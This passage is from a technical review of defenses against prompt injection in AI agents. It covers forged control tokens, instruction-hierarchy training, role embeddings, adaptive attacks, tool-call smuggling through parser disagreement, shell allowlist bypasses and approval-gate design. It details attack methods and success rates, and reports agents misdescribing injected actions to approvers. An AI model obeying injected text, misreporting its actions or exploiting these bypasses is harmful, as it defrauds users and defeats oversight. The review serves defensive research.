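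Spelling out a marker also makes the input longer, which could affect the model by itself. The researchers therefore added the same number of tokens elsewhere in the version with genuine markers, and compared

Δ = success with control tokens − success with ordinary tokens

On Llama 3.1 8B, success fell from 97.8% to 39.7% when the attacker's tool does direct harm. Across three of the four model families, Δ was between 39 and 66 points. On Qwen3-8B it was 8 points for direct harm and about zero for data theft. An earlier study by Deng and colleagues had found no effect on that model, but Zhan and colleagues show that the earlier study's measure was already so close to 100% that it could hardly register an effect.

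The two papers probably disagree less than it appears from their headline numbers. In Yang and colleagues' main test, the imitation already worked 93% of the time, so a genuine token could improve little on it. When the system message contained the defensive sentence, the genuine token added 48 percentage points to the success rate on Llama and 76 on Ministral. A genuine token seems to matter most for models that already resist plainer attacks.

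Zhan and colleagues suggest that this happens because, in the later stages of training, control tokens occur only where a turn really begins or ends, so the model learns to treat their vectors as a reliable signal. In all three pairs of models they compared, the version trained to follow instructions gave genuine markers more weight than the version without that training. Training a model to rely on markers therefore also makes a forged marker more useful to an attacker, so developers who do this should make sure that nobody can forge one.

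An attacker can also replace genuine markers with ordinary text that resembles them. Zhan and colleagues searched through 115 to 133 such alternatives for each of four open models, and the best one for each model came within 1.6 to 12.2 points of the undefended attack. Safe tokenization completely blocks forged control tokens but not this lookalike text, so any defense against it has to come from the model or from limits outside it.

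### Training models to rank instructions

Wallace and colleagues proposed the instruction hierarchy in 2024. It ranks system messages above user messages, and user messages above tool results. OpenAI later added a level for application developers, between system and user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule in terms of sets. Let B₀ contain every possible response, and let Cᵢ contain the responses that satisfy the instructions from role i, starting with the highest. Then

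Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that set is not empty, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

A lower role can narrow what a higher role allows but can't overrule it. If the company's standing instructions allow payments only to registered suppliers, an emailed instruction to pay someone else has no effect. Read literally, the rule still lets an email add any task that no higher role forbids, so the higher instructions need to exclude such additions. The rule also assumes that the model correctly identifies the role each instruction came from. Role spoofing exploits the ranking, because a model that ranks users above tools will give text posing as a user message more authority than it would give tool output.

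StruQ, short for structured queries, dates from the same year. It places reserved delimiters around the instruction and the data, filters those delimiters out of the data, and trains the model on examples in which the data contains an injected instruction that the model should ignore. Its successor SecAlign trains the model on pairs of answers instead. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), a later version for agents, inserts the instruction from one task into the data of another at a random position. The model's own answer to the genuine task becomes the preferred answer y⁺, and its answer to the injected task becomes the rejected answer y⁻. Training then minimizes a standard loss for preferences:

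L = −log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

Here x is the poisoned prompt, π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy from before training, σ is the logistic function, and β sets the weight given to changes from that copy. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from answering the injected task to answering the genuine one. Training does not change how fast the model runs.

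*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of StruQ's test attacks imitates the application's own prompt format to add a fake answer and a fake new instruction. But the test attacks were fixed in advance, which turned out to be a serious limitation.

*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) treats a high-priority instruction as a function and the lower-priority message as its input. If the instruction is to translate a message and the message contains a command, the model should translate the command. Training examples built this way have a definite right answer.

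OpenAI's *IH-Challenge* is the most thorough test of this kind of training on a commercial model. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini on tasks simple enough for a short program to check every answer, such as including a certain word or keeping a PIN secret. During training, a second model wrote conflicting messages and revised them based on whether they worked. Some tasks penalized needless refusals, because a model could otherwise score well by refusing anything that mentions a password.

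Average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. One held-out attack tested a form of role spoofing by inserting a fake system message that handed authority to the attacker, and the trained model resisted it significantly better. On OpenAI's internal benchmark of prompt injections against agents, the score rose from 44% to 100%. The model got slightly worse at ordinary chat, where its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%.

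The researchers also hired 127 people to attack the models and let them revise their attacks. Those who succeeded at a given task shared a bounty, usually $510. The attacks succeeded 36.2% of the time against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one. Adding a monitor to check the trained model's responses reduced the rate to 7.1%. These are real improvements, but a 7.1% success rate is still far too high for a payment system.

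### Labeling every token with its role

A different approach gives the model the role of each token directly, so that it doesn't have to work this out from markers. The best-known version is instructional segment embedding (ISE), from Wu and colleagues. Before a token xₜ enters the model, the software adds a learned vector for its role hₜ to its usual vector:

E(xₜ) = E_token(xₜ) + E_role(hₜ)

This is only as reliable as the role label hₜ. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) describes how developers can extract these labels from the chat template. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) combines role vectors with reserved delimiters for five priority levels, and the delimiters determine each token's level. An outsider who could forge a delimiter might also change the role vectors of the text after it.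 The runtime should therefore set the labels from its own records of where each message came from.

Zverev and colleagues do this in ASIDE, which distinguishes only instructions from data. The software labels every email as data, whatever the email contains, and rotates the vector of each data token by 90 degrees. With vector components in pairs, the rotation is

(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …) → (−x₂, x₁, −x₄, x₃, …)

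ASIDE gives the same word a different vector in an instruction than in an email, without adding parameters to learn. The researchers trained six open models on ordinary instructions, with no examples of attacks. Compared with models that had only delimiters and an explanatory prompt, ASIDE cut the average success rate of StruQ's attacks from 45.6% to 28.1% when the injection came after the data. ISE made almost no difference on average.

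Tests on the models' activations suggest why. A simple classifier separated instructions from data perfectly at the first layer of an ISE model, but in later layers its accuracy fell to about what it was on an ordinary model. It stayed more accurate in the later layers of an ASIDE model. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) addresses this loss by supplying the role again at every layer.

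Edelman and colleagues note that the work on ISE did not test forged special tokens. Yang and colleagues later tested them on both methods, using three related models that differ only in how they separate instructions from data. The table shows results with standard tokenization.

| Test | No role labels | ISE | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain injection succeeds | 7.4% | 15.5% | 0.0% |
| Misspelled markers succeed | 74.0% | 5.4% | 0.3% |
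| Forged user turn succeeds | 61.1% | 26.0% | 0.0% |
| Forged system message succeeds | 98.0% | 20.6% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy without an attack | 86.1% | 85.1% | 74.7% |

ASIDE's results here are the best of any model-level defense against imitation markers, but they come from one base model and a fixed set of attacks, and ASIDE lowered accuracy by 11.4 points. Zverev and colleagues' own tests were less favorable. When the attacker imitated the prompt format on Llama 3.1 8B and placed injections both before and after the data, about 84% of attacks succeeded despite the rotation. Mistral 7B resisted that attack better without the rotation.

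*Multi-Stream LLMs* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) goes further than labels by giving the system, the user and the model separate columns of text. At every step the model reads one token from each input column and writes one to each output column, and each new token can depend on everything earlier in all the columns. The columns replace turn markers, so an attacker has no genuine marker to imitate.

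Su and colleagues compared models trained this way with models trained on the same data in one stream, again without examples of attacks. On the version of the StruQ attacks closest to training, attack success fell from 76.0% to 42.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 80.7% to 41.9% for Qwen3-4B. In a game where the attacker tries to extract a password, attack success stayed above 95% for both models. The models were small, the attacks came through the user's column, and the researchers didn't test forged special tokens.

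Separate streams only partly resemble the separate signaling channel that fixed the telephone network, because the multi-stream model still mixes all of its columns in one learned computation. Nothing prevents text in one column from influencing the model as if it had come from another.

*Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds special tokens to the input and leaves the model itself unchanged. The tokens' vectors are optimized to make the model resist injections, and the paper reports robustness comparable to that of training the model to resist them. Developers can omit the tokens when security matters less. The tokens make the model more cautious but don't identify who wrote each part of the input.

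### Marking and escaping tool output

Developers who can't retrain a model or change its tokenizer often change the text instead. Spotlighting uses delimiters to mark which text the model should trust. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the tool output, so that the model reads it last. Both take little effort, and both reduced the success rates of known attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark to as low as 1%. Guo and colleagues found that sandwiching made the original GPT-5 Mini more robust but slightly less capable. After the hierarchy training, similar additions improved robustness only a little and reduced capability more, and some made the model both less robust and less capable.

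Escaping protects parsers because they follow fixed rules about escaped characters, but a model relies on learned patterns and may still treat an escaped marker as real. In Yang and colleagues' tests, forged user turns still succeeded 94.7% of the time after the characters of marker names were replaced with look-alikes. Replacing each name with a placeholder raised the success rate of forged tool results from 33.1% to 64.4%.

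A runtime should still escape tool output, but a developer would have to test each model and format separately to measure any benefit to the model.

### Attackers who adapt

Most of the rates so far come from attacks that researchers chose before testing the defense. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, instead designed attacks for each of 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. They used automated search, reinforcement learning, gradient methods and a competition with more than 500 participants. Most of the defenses had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

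The attack success rate rose from as low as 1% to above 95% against Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, and from 2% to 96% against Meta-SecAlign. The attack on StruQ succeeded in every case the researchers tried, and most of the attempts against defenses of this type impersonated system-level prompts. StruQ had filtered out its own delimiters and trained against a known imitation, yet the model still accepted other text as coming from the system. Attacks also got past three of the four filters that scan for injections more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth 71% of the time.

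These attackers had large computing budgets and, in many cases, feedback on how close they had come. Someone who emails a single invoice to the office assistant has neither. The numbers therefore measure whether a determined attacker can break a defense, and are weak evidence of how often an ordinary company would be successfully attacked. But an attacker can practice on a private copy of an open model as long as necessary before sending anything.

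Nasr and colleagues attribute the defenses' weakness to training on fixed sets of attacks. They write that in image recognition, only training that keeps generating new attacks against the current model has produced meaningful robustness. *IH-Challenge* uses this kind of training, which may explain why it held up fairly well against paid attackers. But when Guo and colleagues froze the finished model and trained an automated attacker against it, the attacker's success rate kept climbing. The 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues studied did not include role embeddings or separate streams, so ASIDE's low attack success rates have not yet been tested in the same way.

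### A boundary or a lower failure rate

A security boundary has to hold for every input, including one designed to defeat it. Safe tokenization is the only measure here that meets that standard, and it guarantees only that text in a message can never become a control token. Anyone who runs an open model should adopt it, because it takes almost no effort and removes a vulnerability that better training may worsen. It does not guarantee what the model will do with the ordinary tokens it receives.

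Training, role labels, separate streams and delimiters make models fail less often. If fewer emails fool the office assistant, the finance manager sees fewer fraudulent payment requests and is less likely to approve one by habit. But none of them justifies removing the approval gate or letting the model's classification of the sender determine whether a payment may go ahead.

OpenAI reaches a similar conclusion about its own products. It argues that an attacker needs both a way to influence the agent and an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party. Filters and training can't reliably prevent the influence, so the system has to restrict the action. In the office assistant, the command firewall can do this only if it interprets each command the same way as the program that runs it.

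## When the checker and the executor read a command differently

Suppose a payment call reaches the office assistant's command firewall with two account numbers under the same field name, first the supplier's, then a thief's. The firewall's parser keeps the first number, and the firewall finds it in the company's register and allows the payment. The executor's parser keeps the last number, so the executor pays the thief. The firewall also writes the audit log, so the log records a payment to the supplier.

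This is parser disagreement, in which two components parse the same bytes as two different commands. The policy was correct, and it was correctly applied to the call as the firewall parsed it. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz call the attack tool-call smuggling. They point out that testing either parser alone would find nothing wrong, because the flaw exists only when the two are combined.

Let b be the bytes of a call, g(b) the firewall's reading of them and e(b) the executor's. Let F be the set of fields that the policy uses. An approval covers the call that runs if, for every b that the firewall allows,

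g(b)[f] = e(b)[f] for every f in F

The policy's decision depends only on the fields in F. If the two readings agree on those fields, the policy would have allowed e(b) as well. But an attacker may be able to use a field that the policy ignores, so F also has to include everything that can change what the executor does.

A message authentication code over b doesn't help, because both readings come from the same unchanged bytes.

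### Why one tool call can have several readings

Models usually write the arguments of a tool call in JSON, a text format for named fields and their values. The JSON standard recommends that the names in an object be unique ("SHOULD be unique") but doesn't require it. JavaScript keeps the last copy of a repeated name, while other parsers keep the first or reject the whole object. Some parsers also ignore letter case in names. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz find six points at which two components can make different choices.

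| What a component has to decide | Assumption that can fail | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Which fields the object contains | All parsers keep the same copy of a repeated name and treat the same names as equal | Reject repeated names and names that differ only by case |
| What type a value has | Very large numbers, and numbers written as text, mean the same everywhere | Reject numbers that change when a program reads and rewrites them |
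| What an escaped character means | A filter that searches the raw text finds the words the executor will use | Check the parsed value |
| Where the call ends | Every component rejects a call that was cut off in transit | Check only complete calls |
| Which fields and defaults apply | The firewall and the executor use the same schema in the same way | Keep only approved fields and fill in defaults once |
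| Which call an approval belongs to | Calls arrive in the order of their IDs | Tie each approval and result to one ID |

To measure how common this is, the researchers gave the same bytes to 17 configurations of real software, 12 that parse arguments and 5 that check them against a schema. Of the 55 pairs of deployed parsers, 43 read at least one repeated or disguised field name differently. Two official libraries for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tool servers, handled names the same way but types differently. In 22 of the type tests, at least one library accepted the input, and in 21 of those the other rejected it.

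They also collected 4,693 distinct tool schemas from 106 public MCP servers. For 558 of them (11.9%), different components produced different arguments or verdicts. In all but 17 of the 558, the difference was whether a component fills in default values, which matters only if a default changes what the tool does. The 11.9% is therefore not the share of tools that an attacker could exploit. This difference can also arise without an attacker, since five of six commercial models always left out an optional field in one test. More worryingly, every schema accepted undeclared fields, so a firewall that checks only the declared ones may let others through unexamined.

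Some of these mismatches led to working attacks on benchmark tasks. In an airline test, the firewall approved the cancellation of the user's own reservation, but the executor cancelled another customer's and refunded $1,203, because only the firewall ignored letter case in field names. In another test, a filter searched the raw text for a forbidden file name and missed it because one letter was escaped. The executor decoded the letter and created the file.

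Similar flaws have occurred in released software. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27896*, the official MCP library for Go matched field names regardless of case, although the protocol defines exact names. Version 1.3.1 replaced the decoder with a case-sensitive one, but the new decoder ignored an invisible character in names and needed its own fix. GitLab's *Envoy AI Proxy* (2026) describes a gateway that had the same case problem and also rewrote what it read, so it could turn a call that an earlier check had approved into a valid call to a different tool. Version 0.6.0 of the gateway fixed this.

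### Who can deliver such a call

The supplier can only write an email and hope the model copies the necessary irregularity into its next tool call. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz tested this on ten models with a document that asked them to copy values byte for byte. They found no repeated or disguised field name in any model's call. They could inspect the raw text for three of the models, and it contained no repeated name in 195 trials, including 120 where the request explicitly asked for both copies. For the other seven, they saw only the parsed call, which would hide a repetition.

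The attack on the file filter also failed when a model made the calls. Of 100 calls that carried the attacker's file name, the firewall blocked 72 because the model had written the name plainly. The other 28 created harmless files with odd names.

Most of these attacks therefore require control of a point on the network path, such as a compromised gateway. An attacker there could rewrite the payment, but a firewall further along would detect the new account number and block the call. Parsing differences between the firewall and the executor let the rewritten call through. The attacker may also have to act after the last component that parses the call and writes it out again, because that process removes repeated names and escapes.

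One of the two exceptions is tools that take an argument that is itself JSON text, which models copy faithfully. The models kept a disguised field name in 82 of 84 calls, and when the researchers replayed those 82, a Python firewall and a Go executor parsed each one differently from each other. Only 24 of the 5,778 tools in the survey were documented as taking JSON text, so such tools are probably rare, but a stranger's document is enough to attack them.

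The other exception requires a malicious tool server. In the test, the server offered a copy of an official file-reading tool with one added required field, and a shared note contained instructions for filling it in. The models entered the name of the user's workstation in 29 of 30 trials. The firewall checked the call against the official schema, which accepted undeclared fields. It neither checked nor logged the added field. An operator can prevent this by making the approved schema reject undeclared fields.

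### Allowlists that identify a command by its text

Coding agents often run commands through a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. Many of their firewalls parse the command text, compare it with an allowlist and then pass the original text to the shell, which parses it again. OpenClaw did this, and in February 2026 its developers patched three flaws in its allowlist within days of each other. Suwansathit and colleagues trace all three to the assumption that a command's text is enough to identify what the command will do.

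- OpenClaw's parser handled a command split across two lines differently from the shell and missed a second command nested inside. It now rejects any command with such a split.
- BusyBox is one program that contains many others, including a shell. If a user chose to always allow a command run through BusyBox, OpenClaw stored BusyBox itself as approved, and the approval then covered anything BusyBox could run. OpenClaw now looks for the inner program and stores nothing if it can't safely identify one.
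- Some standard tools accept shortened option names. OpenClaw compared options with a list of forbidden ones in full, so a shortened name passed. It now expands abbreviations first and rejects unknown or ambiguous options.

Each patch made the checker behave a little more like the shell and the programs it starts, and that work has no obvious end. Suwansathit and colleagues suggest instead running allowlisted programs directly, with a list of arguments and no shell.

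A command's behavior also depends on environment variables, named settings that a program receives when it starts. An environment variable can determine which helper program runs, for example. OpenClaw's approval code and execution code normalized the names of these settings differently. OSV's *OpenClaw* (2026), the entry for GHSA-98ch-45wp-ch47, explains that the approval code could leave out names in a form that Windows accepts, while the execution code still applied them. An approved command could therefore run with settings that the approval did not cover. In terms of the condition above, e(b) contained fields missing from g(b). Release 2026.4.2 fixed the flaw by making the approval code normalize names the same way as the execution code.

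In an earlier flaw on Windows, the approval text and the audit log could show a harmless command while the machine ran extra arguments after it. According to OSV's *OpenClaw has Windows system.run approval mismatch on cmd.exe /c trailing arguments* (2026), the fix was to use one shared routine to validate, approve, execute and log the command. This is better than aligning two separate routines, which can become inconsistent again.

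Other coding agents have the same design. *Coding-Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a flaw in Mistral Vibe in which the checker found only an allowed command, but the shell also ran a hidden one. Version 2.25.4 fixed it. A similar misreading in Roo Code will probably never get an official fix because its developers archived the project in May 2026. Cornelißen advises users to switch.

Li (2026), in *ParseGap*, counted 171 public advisories about bypassed shell approvals between July 2025 and October 2026, 113 of them for OpenClaw. Li then ran the unmodified checkers of eight coding agents on test commands, and ran the same commands in an isolated container to see what they did. Some checkers missed a command that the shell ran. All eight also failed on commands that they and the shell read identically, because some programs that normally only display information can write files or start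 other programs when given certain arguments. Of 55 such cases, the strictest checker allowed 9 and the most permissive allowed 47. In one agent, a matching allow rule also turned off the operating-system sandbox that would have blocked the write. Li reported the new flaws to the active vendors in November 2026 and withheld the details of those without a patch.

In live trials, every agent produced a prohibited effect with each of two models. Li asked the models directly to run the commands, so the trials show that the flaws are reachable but don't measure how often an attacker would succeed. In two agents, Li also planted the instructions in a project file, and the prohibited effect occurred in 12 of 18 trials. An outsider's text can therefore trigger the effect without the outsider having a position on the network. Like the JSON text that models copied faithfully, a shell command is a string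 that the model writes as an argument and another program parses later.

### What formal language theory says about two parsers

Researchers knew about this kind of failure long before AI agents existed. Network monitors in the 1990s could reassemble traffic into something different from what the protected computer received. *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, by Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, describes this case and a similar one with website certificates. When a certificate contained several site names, one library checked only the first, while some browsers accepted later ones.

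*Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) argues that components exchanging messages must interpret them identically, and that the message format determines whether anyone can verify this. Its approach, language-theoretic security, treats a program's valid inputs as a formal language and the code that reads them as a recognizer for that language. An algorithm can decide whether two grammars accept the same inputs if they describe regular languages, the simplest class, or deterministic context-free languages, which allow nesting but can be read from left to right with a stack and no guessing. For more powerful grammars the question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it in every case. Tests may still find a disagreement, but passing them doesn't prove that there are none.

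The article on network stacks calls JSON arguably the closest format to what it recommends for exchanging nested data. That makes sense for JSON's grammar, but most disagreements in tool calls arise after the text has been accepted as grammatical. Two parsers can accept the same texts and find the same fields in the same order, then keep different copies of a repeated field. A deterministic context-free grammar can't require two names of unlimited length to differ, so a rule against repeated fields has to come from outside the grammar.

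Recent work applies the theory to narrower formats. *Certified Splitting* (2026) proves that a program can decide whether two regular sets of tokens ever divide an input differently, and can produce an example if they do. This covers only the division into tokens, not their meaning. *CBCL* (2026) defines a language with a deterministic context-free grammar for messages between agents. To deal with differences in encoding, it also permits only one way to write each message, called the canonical form.

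Shell commands are much harder to check, because their meaning depends on variables, the current directory and which files exist. For database queries, Sassaman and colleagues recommend defining the small subset of the query language that an application needs and generating a parser for only that subset. The same approach works for shells, as long as nothing parses the command a second time.

### Parsing each call once

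If the firewall and the executor use the result of a single parse, they have no second reading to disagree about. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz build this repair as follows:

1. The operator stores an approved schema for each tool and marks any argument that contains JSON text.
2. One parser reads the original bytes, including the marked JSON text.
3. The runtime keeps only the fields in the approved schema, at every level of nesting, and fills in the defaults.
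4. The firewall applies its policy to the resulting object. A filter that needs text searches a fresh written version of that object.
5. If the executor is in the same process, it receives the object itself. Otherwise the firewall writes the object in a canonical form and seals it, together with the call's ID, using a key that it shares with the executor.
6. The executor checks the seal before parsing and runs the call only under that ID. It seals the result in the same way, so that nobody can attach the result to another call.

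After this, it doesn't matter which copy of a repeated account number the parser keeps. If it keeps the thief's, the firewall checks the thief's number and blocks the payment.

The researchers tested the shared parse and several weaker designs against 7,412 crafted inputs. With no defense, 361 of the inputs caused one pair of firewall and executor to run the attacker's action. Strict schema validation only reduced that to 352, because nearly all of the inputs were valid under the schema and the executor still parsed the original bytes. Parsing once at the firewall but forwarding the original bytes left the number at 361. The shared parse let none through on any pair tested and blocked none of 1,120 ordinary calls.

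Comparing two parsers and rejecting the call if they disagree works better than strict validation, but only if the parsers interpret the malicious input differently. In a smaller test, two configurations of the same Python parser caught repeated names but missed a disguised name, which both treated as a separate field and the executor did not. No pair caught the escaped word, because the parsers all interpreted it the same way and only the raw-text filter missed it.

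The design should produce a result of zero, so this result mainly confirms that the implementation follows the design. Removing parts of the design is a more informative test. Without the step that drops undeclared fields, 48 inputs got through on one executor. Without the step that parses JSON text, all 154 irregular names and escapes that models had copied into that text got through. Without the seal, an attacker between the firewall and the executor could insert repeated names that worked on five of six executors.

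The implementation has gaps that an operator would need to fill. It doesn't check types or handle schemas that offer alternative forms, and it parses JSON text only where the schema marks it, which none of the surveyed schemas do. The seal has the same limits as any tag made with a shared key, and it still needs nonces to stop replays. The repair can't correct a call that the checker and the executor read the same way, such as a payment to a thief's account that the model copied from an invoice.

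Li's ShellPlan applies the same principle to shell commands. It translates a subset of the shell language into a plan, checks the plan, and starts each program without a shell. It also has a list of permitted arguments for each common program. An earlier prototype without this list allowed 32 of the 55 cases in which a permitted program did something prohibited. The finished version allowed none of 4,174 attack commands, and the check usually took about a millisecond per task.

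The restricted subset makes some legitimate work harder. With ShellPlan, six leading models completed all 36 standard development tasks. Four smaller models completed 18 of 40 harmless tasks, compared with 33 without a check, because they were worse at rewriting commands that ShellPlan had refused. In one set of recorded agent sessions, ShellPlan accepted none of 108 read-only steps because every command began by changing the directory, which it doesn't support. Li suggests adding this support, which many developers would need before they could use the tool.

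ShellPlan's guarantee about effects covers only programs with a list of permitted arguments. Li replayed other recorded sessions under a policy that also allowed a common test runner, and 44 of 398 approved commands, all of them test runs, had effects the policy was supposed to prevent. In each case, the command that ran was exactly the one ShellPlan had approved, but a test runner executes whatever code the project contains, and the approval didn't cover that code.

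## What an approval has to prove

In Li's tests, commands that matched their approvals exactly still had effects that nobody had approved. Similarly, the finance manager might agree to have the office assistant pay the supplier €1,800 and later find that the money went to a thief. The agent may have produced the approval itself, or the executor may have made a different payment from the one the manager approved.

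Kodathala and colleagues propose a criterion that covers both failures. An approval protects an action only if an attacker who has taken over the agent can't produce the approval, and only if it commits to exactly the action that runs.

The first condition, taken from multi-factor authentication, is that an approval must come through a channel the attacker does not also control. A one-time code adds protection because a thief who has stolen the password still lacks the code. If the victim types both into the same fake login page, the thief gets both and the code adds no protection. An agent that asks for permission in its own chat and reads the answer there has the same problem. In one case from *Agents of Chaos*, an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, but both answers came from the stranger who had requested it. In another, two agents correctly distrusted an email,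 then asked the owner's Discord account to confirm that it was genuine, although an attacker might have controlled that account too.

The second condition comes from a payment law, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018). Its chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication* requires payment providers to show the payer the amount and the payee, and to generate an authentication code specific to both. The provider may accept the code only for that amount and payee, so someone who intercepts a code for €1,800 to the supplier can't use it to pay anyone else. The European Banking Authority (EBA) says the code for a batch of payments must be specific to the total and the payees, which would suit an assistant that pays a week's invoices together. The regulation doesn't prescribe a technology, and the EBA notes that the payer's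 device doesn't have to compute the code.

### Seven properties on one invoice

Kodathala and colleagues divide the criterion into seven properties. The table applies them to the €1,800 payment.

| Property | What it requires | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | The agent can't read, forge, answer, cover up or reuse the manager's approval | The agent approves its own payment |
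| Binding | The approval covers the account, the amount and every other argument | Someone changes the account after the manager agrees |
| Single use | The approval expires and releases one payment | The supplier gets paid twice |
| Trusted rendering | Code outside the agent's reach draws the request from the actual call | The agent describes a payment to a thief as the supplier's |
| Verifiable record | An auditor can check the approval without trusting the company's software | Nobody can prove later what the manager approved |
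| Scope | A standing approval covers only what the manager agreed to leave open | An approval for one supplier releases money to another |
| Flood resistance | The agent can't get an approval by asking repeatedly | The manager gives in to the twentieth request |

Independence depends on what the agent can reach, including its tools, the channels it writes to and the machine it runs on. A security key can be independent of the agent if it is on the manager's phone, but not if it is on an office server that the agent controls.

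An approval with all seven properties can still release a fraudulent payment. If the supplier's invoice is fake and the request displays it accurately, the manager may agree to pay it.

### How ten runtimes handle an approval

Kodathala and colleagues audited the approval features of ten agent runtimes. They tested nine and only read the released code of the tenth, OpenClaw. One of the nine, smolagents, has no approval feature. The audit doesn't cover Claude Code, Codex or Cursor. It measures what a developer gets by default, so a careful team could close several of the gaps.

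The researchers could test eight approval features for binding, meaning whether the call that runs is the one the person approved. Three resisted every change to an approved call, including OpenAI's Agents SDK, which rejects a resumed run if its arguments differ from those approved. Google's ADK stopped changes made through its normal interface but not changes to its stored sessions. In the other four, from LangGraph, Agno, Pydantic AI and CrewAI, the arguments could change between approval and execution. Their approvals are reliable only if nobody alters the saved state, the message history or the call itself in the meantime. The fix is to store the approved call and run that copy, as OpenClaw's newer design for node hosts does.

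Earlier research reported the flaw in Agno up to version 3.0.9, and Kodathala and colleagues reproduced it in 3.0.10 and 3.1.3, the latest release they tested. An operator who upgraded past the published range could reasonably but wrongly have believed they were safe.

In five features, an approval could release the same action twice if someone restored an earlier state of the run. None of the seven features the researchers tested for flooding limited the number of approval requests, and in five runtimes a single model turn raised 20. By the researchers' reading, no runtime produces a signed record that an outsider could verify.

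Some dedicated approval protocols do better. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) rejected every attempt to get a different payment past its signed limits. But its sample approval card displays a name the merchant chooses, while the approval is tied to the merchant's ID, so two merchants can look the same to the buyer. Microsoft's design ties an approval to the whole action, and every attempt to substitute another action failed. But it accepted 50 pending requests, because it leaves rate limits to the surrounding software.

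The Model Context Protocol lets a tool server ask the user a question through a form. In the tests, the official Python library passed on whatever the server wrote, and two payments of different sizes to different accounts produced identical requests to the user. The protocol's specification directs sensitive questions to a separate web page. A developer who uses the form for payments is trusting the server to describe its action accurately.

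### The Agent Step-Up design

As a reference defense, Kodathala and colleagues built Agent Step-Up, a gateway on a separate machine that the agent can't control. For the office assistant, it would work like this:

1. The agent sends the gateway a payment call and may add an explanation in its own words.
2. The gateway converts the call into a canonical description Δ, which includes the tool, each argument and its type, every recipient or account, the session and an expiry time. It rejects any argument that the tool's schema doesn't declare.
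3. The gateway's policy allows the call, denies it or requires approval. If the call needs approval, the gateway stores Δ and gives the agent only a reference number.
4. The manager opens the gateway's approval page on a phone. Trusted code draws a card from Δ, with the agent's explanation in a separate box marked as untrusted.
5. If the manager agrees, the phone signs a value that commits to Δ, using a passkey, a private key that stays on the phone.
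6. The gateway verifies the signature, marks the approval as used and executes the stored Δ.

If the agent sends different arguments after the approval, the gateway refuses to run them. As with the shared parse, the executor uses the same version of the call that was checked, so there is no second version it could interpret incorrectly.

The signed value is built from two hashes. With H as the hash function SHA-256, the gateway first computes a digest of the action and then the challenge for the phone to sign:

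h = H(Δ)

c = H(h, id, n, g)

Here id identifies the approval request, n is a nonce, and g is the digest of a standing approval, or empty if the manager doesn't grant one. The gateway also adds a fixed label and writes the fields in a canonical format before hashing them. If anyone changes the account number, h changes, so c changes too, and the old signature no longer verifies.

The signature also provides the verifiable record, because an auditor can check it with the manager's public key.

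The card has to prevent several kinds of deception. Its title names every recipient, so an extra one can't be hidden among the arguments. The card shows invisible characters as visible marks and adds a warning to long values. It puts the agent's names for arguments in a separate section, so they can't be mistaken for the card's trusted labels.

When approving a card, the manager can tick "allow similar". The gateway then creates a standing approval with limits on the number of uses, total amount and duration. The amount may vary up to a cap, but the recipient and the account cannot change. Even with a standing approval, the default policy requires the manager's approval again after five actions or $200 in ten minutes, so an agent can't split a large payment into many small ones. To limit flooding, the gateway shows one pending card per session and locks out a requester after three refusals.

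Kodathala and colleagues used the theorem prover Tamarin to prove that the gateway runs only actions that the human approved, and runs each approved action at most once. The first result rests on three assumptions:

- The manager decides from the trusted part of the card and not from the agent's explanation.
- Only the owner of a phone can register the first passkey for an account.
- The approval page shows the card that matches the value it asks the phone to sign.

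When the researchers removed any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found an attack. The third matters because a phone doesn't display the value it signs, so whoever controlled the approval page could show the manager one payment and have the phone sign another.

### What each part of the design adds

In scripted tests, Kodathala and colleagues compared Agent Step-Up with weaker designs. When an approval covered a whole session instead of one action, attackers could always substitute a different action, reuse the approval or extend it to a new recipient. None of these attacks worked against Agent Step-Up. The results mostly confirm that the code does what the proof requires, but they also show that a session-wide approval gives little protection.

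Trusted rendering matters when the agent misdescribes its actions. The researchers replayed 609 pairs of user and injected tasks from AgentDojo, with the agent describing the injected action as the task the user expected. When the approver saw only the agent's description, 54% of the attacks succeeded. With the trusted card, 3% succeeded, all through actions that the policy allowed without approval.

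The approver in that test was a program that compared the whole card with the correct action, which no person does reliably. A second simulated approver treated the agent's explanation as true whenever it was on the screen. With this approver, the trusted card made no difference, and 54% of the attacks still succeeded. Removing the explanation cut the success rate to 5%. A developer who keeps the explanation on the card relies on people to read the rest of it, so leaving it out seems safer.

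European payment law only requires a bank to show the payee and the amount, which is too little for an agent with other tools. An email, for example, has a subject, a body and perhaps a hidden extra recipient, and an approval card limited to payee and amount shows none of the text. In a test with a simulated approver that sometimes overlooked details, this short card let through 20% of attacks, while the full card let through 6%.

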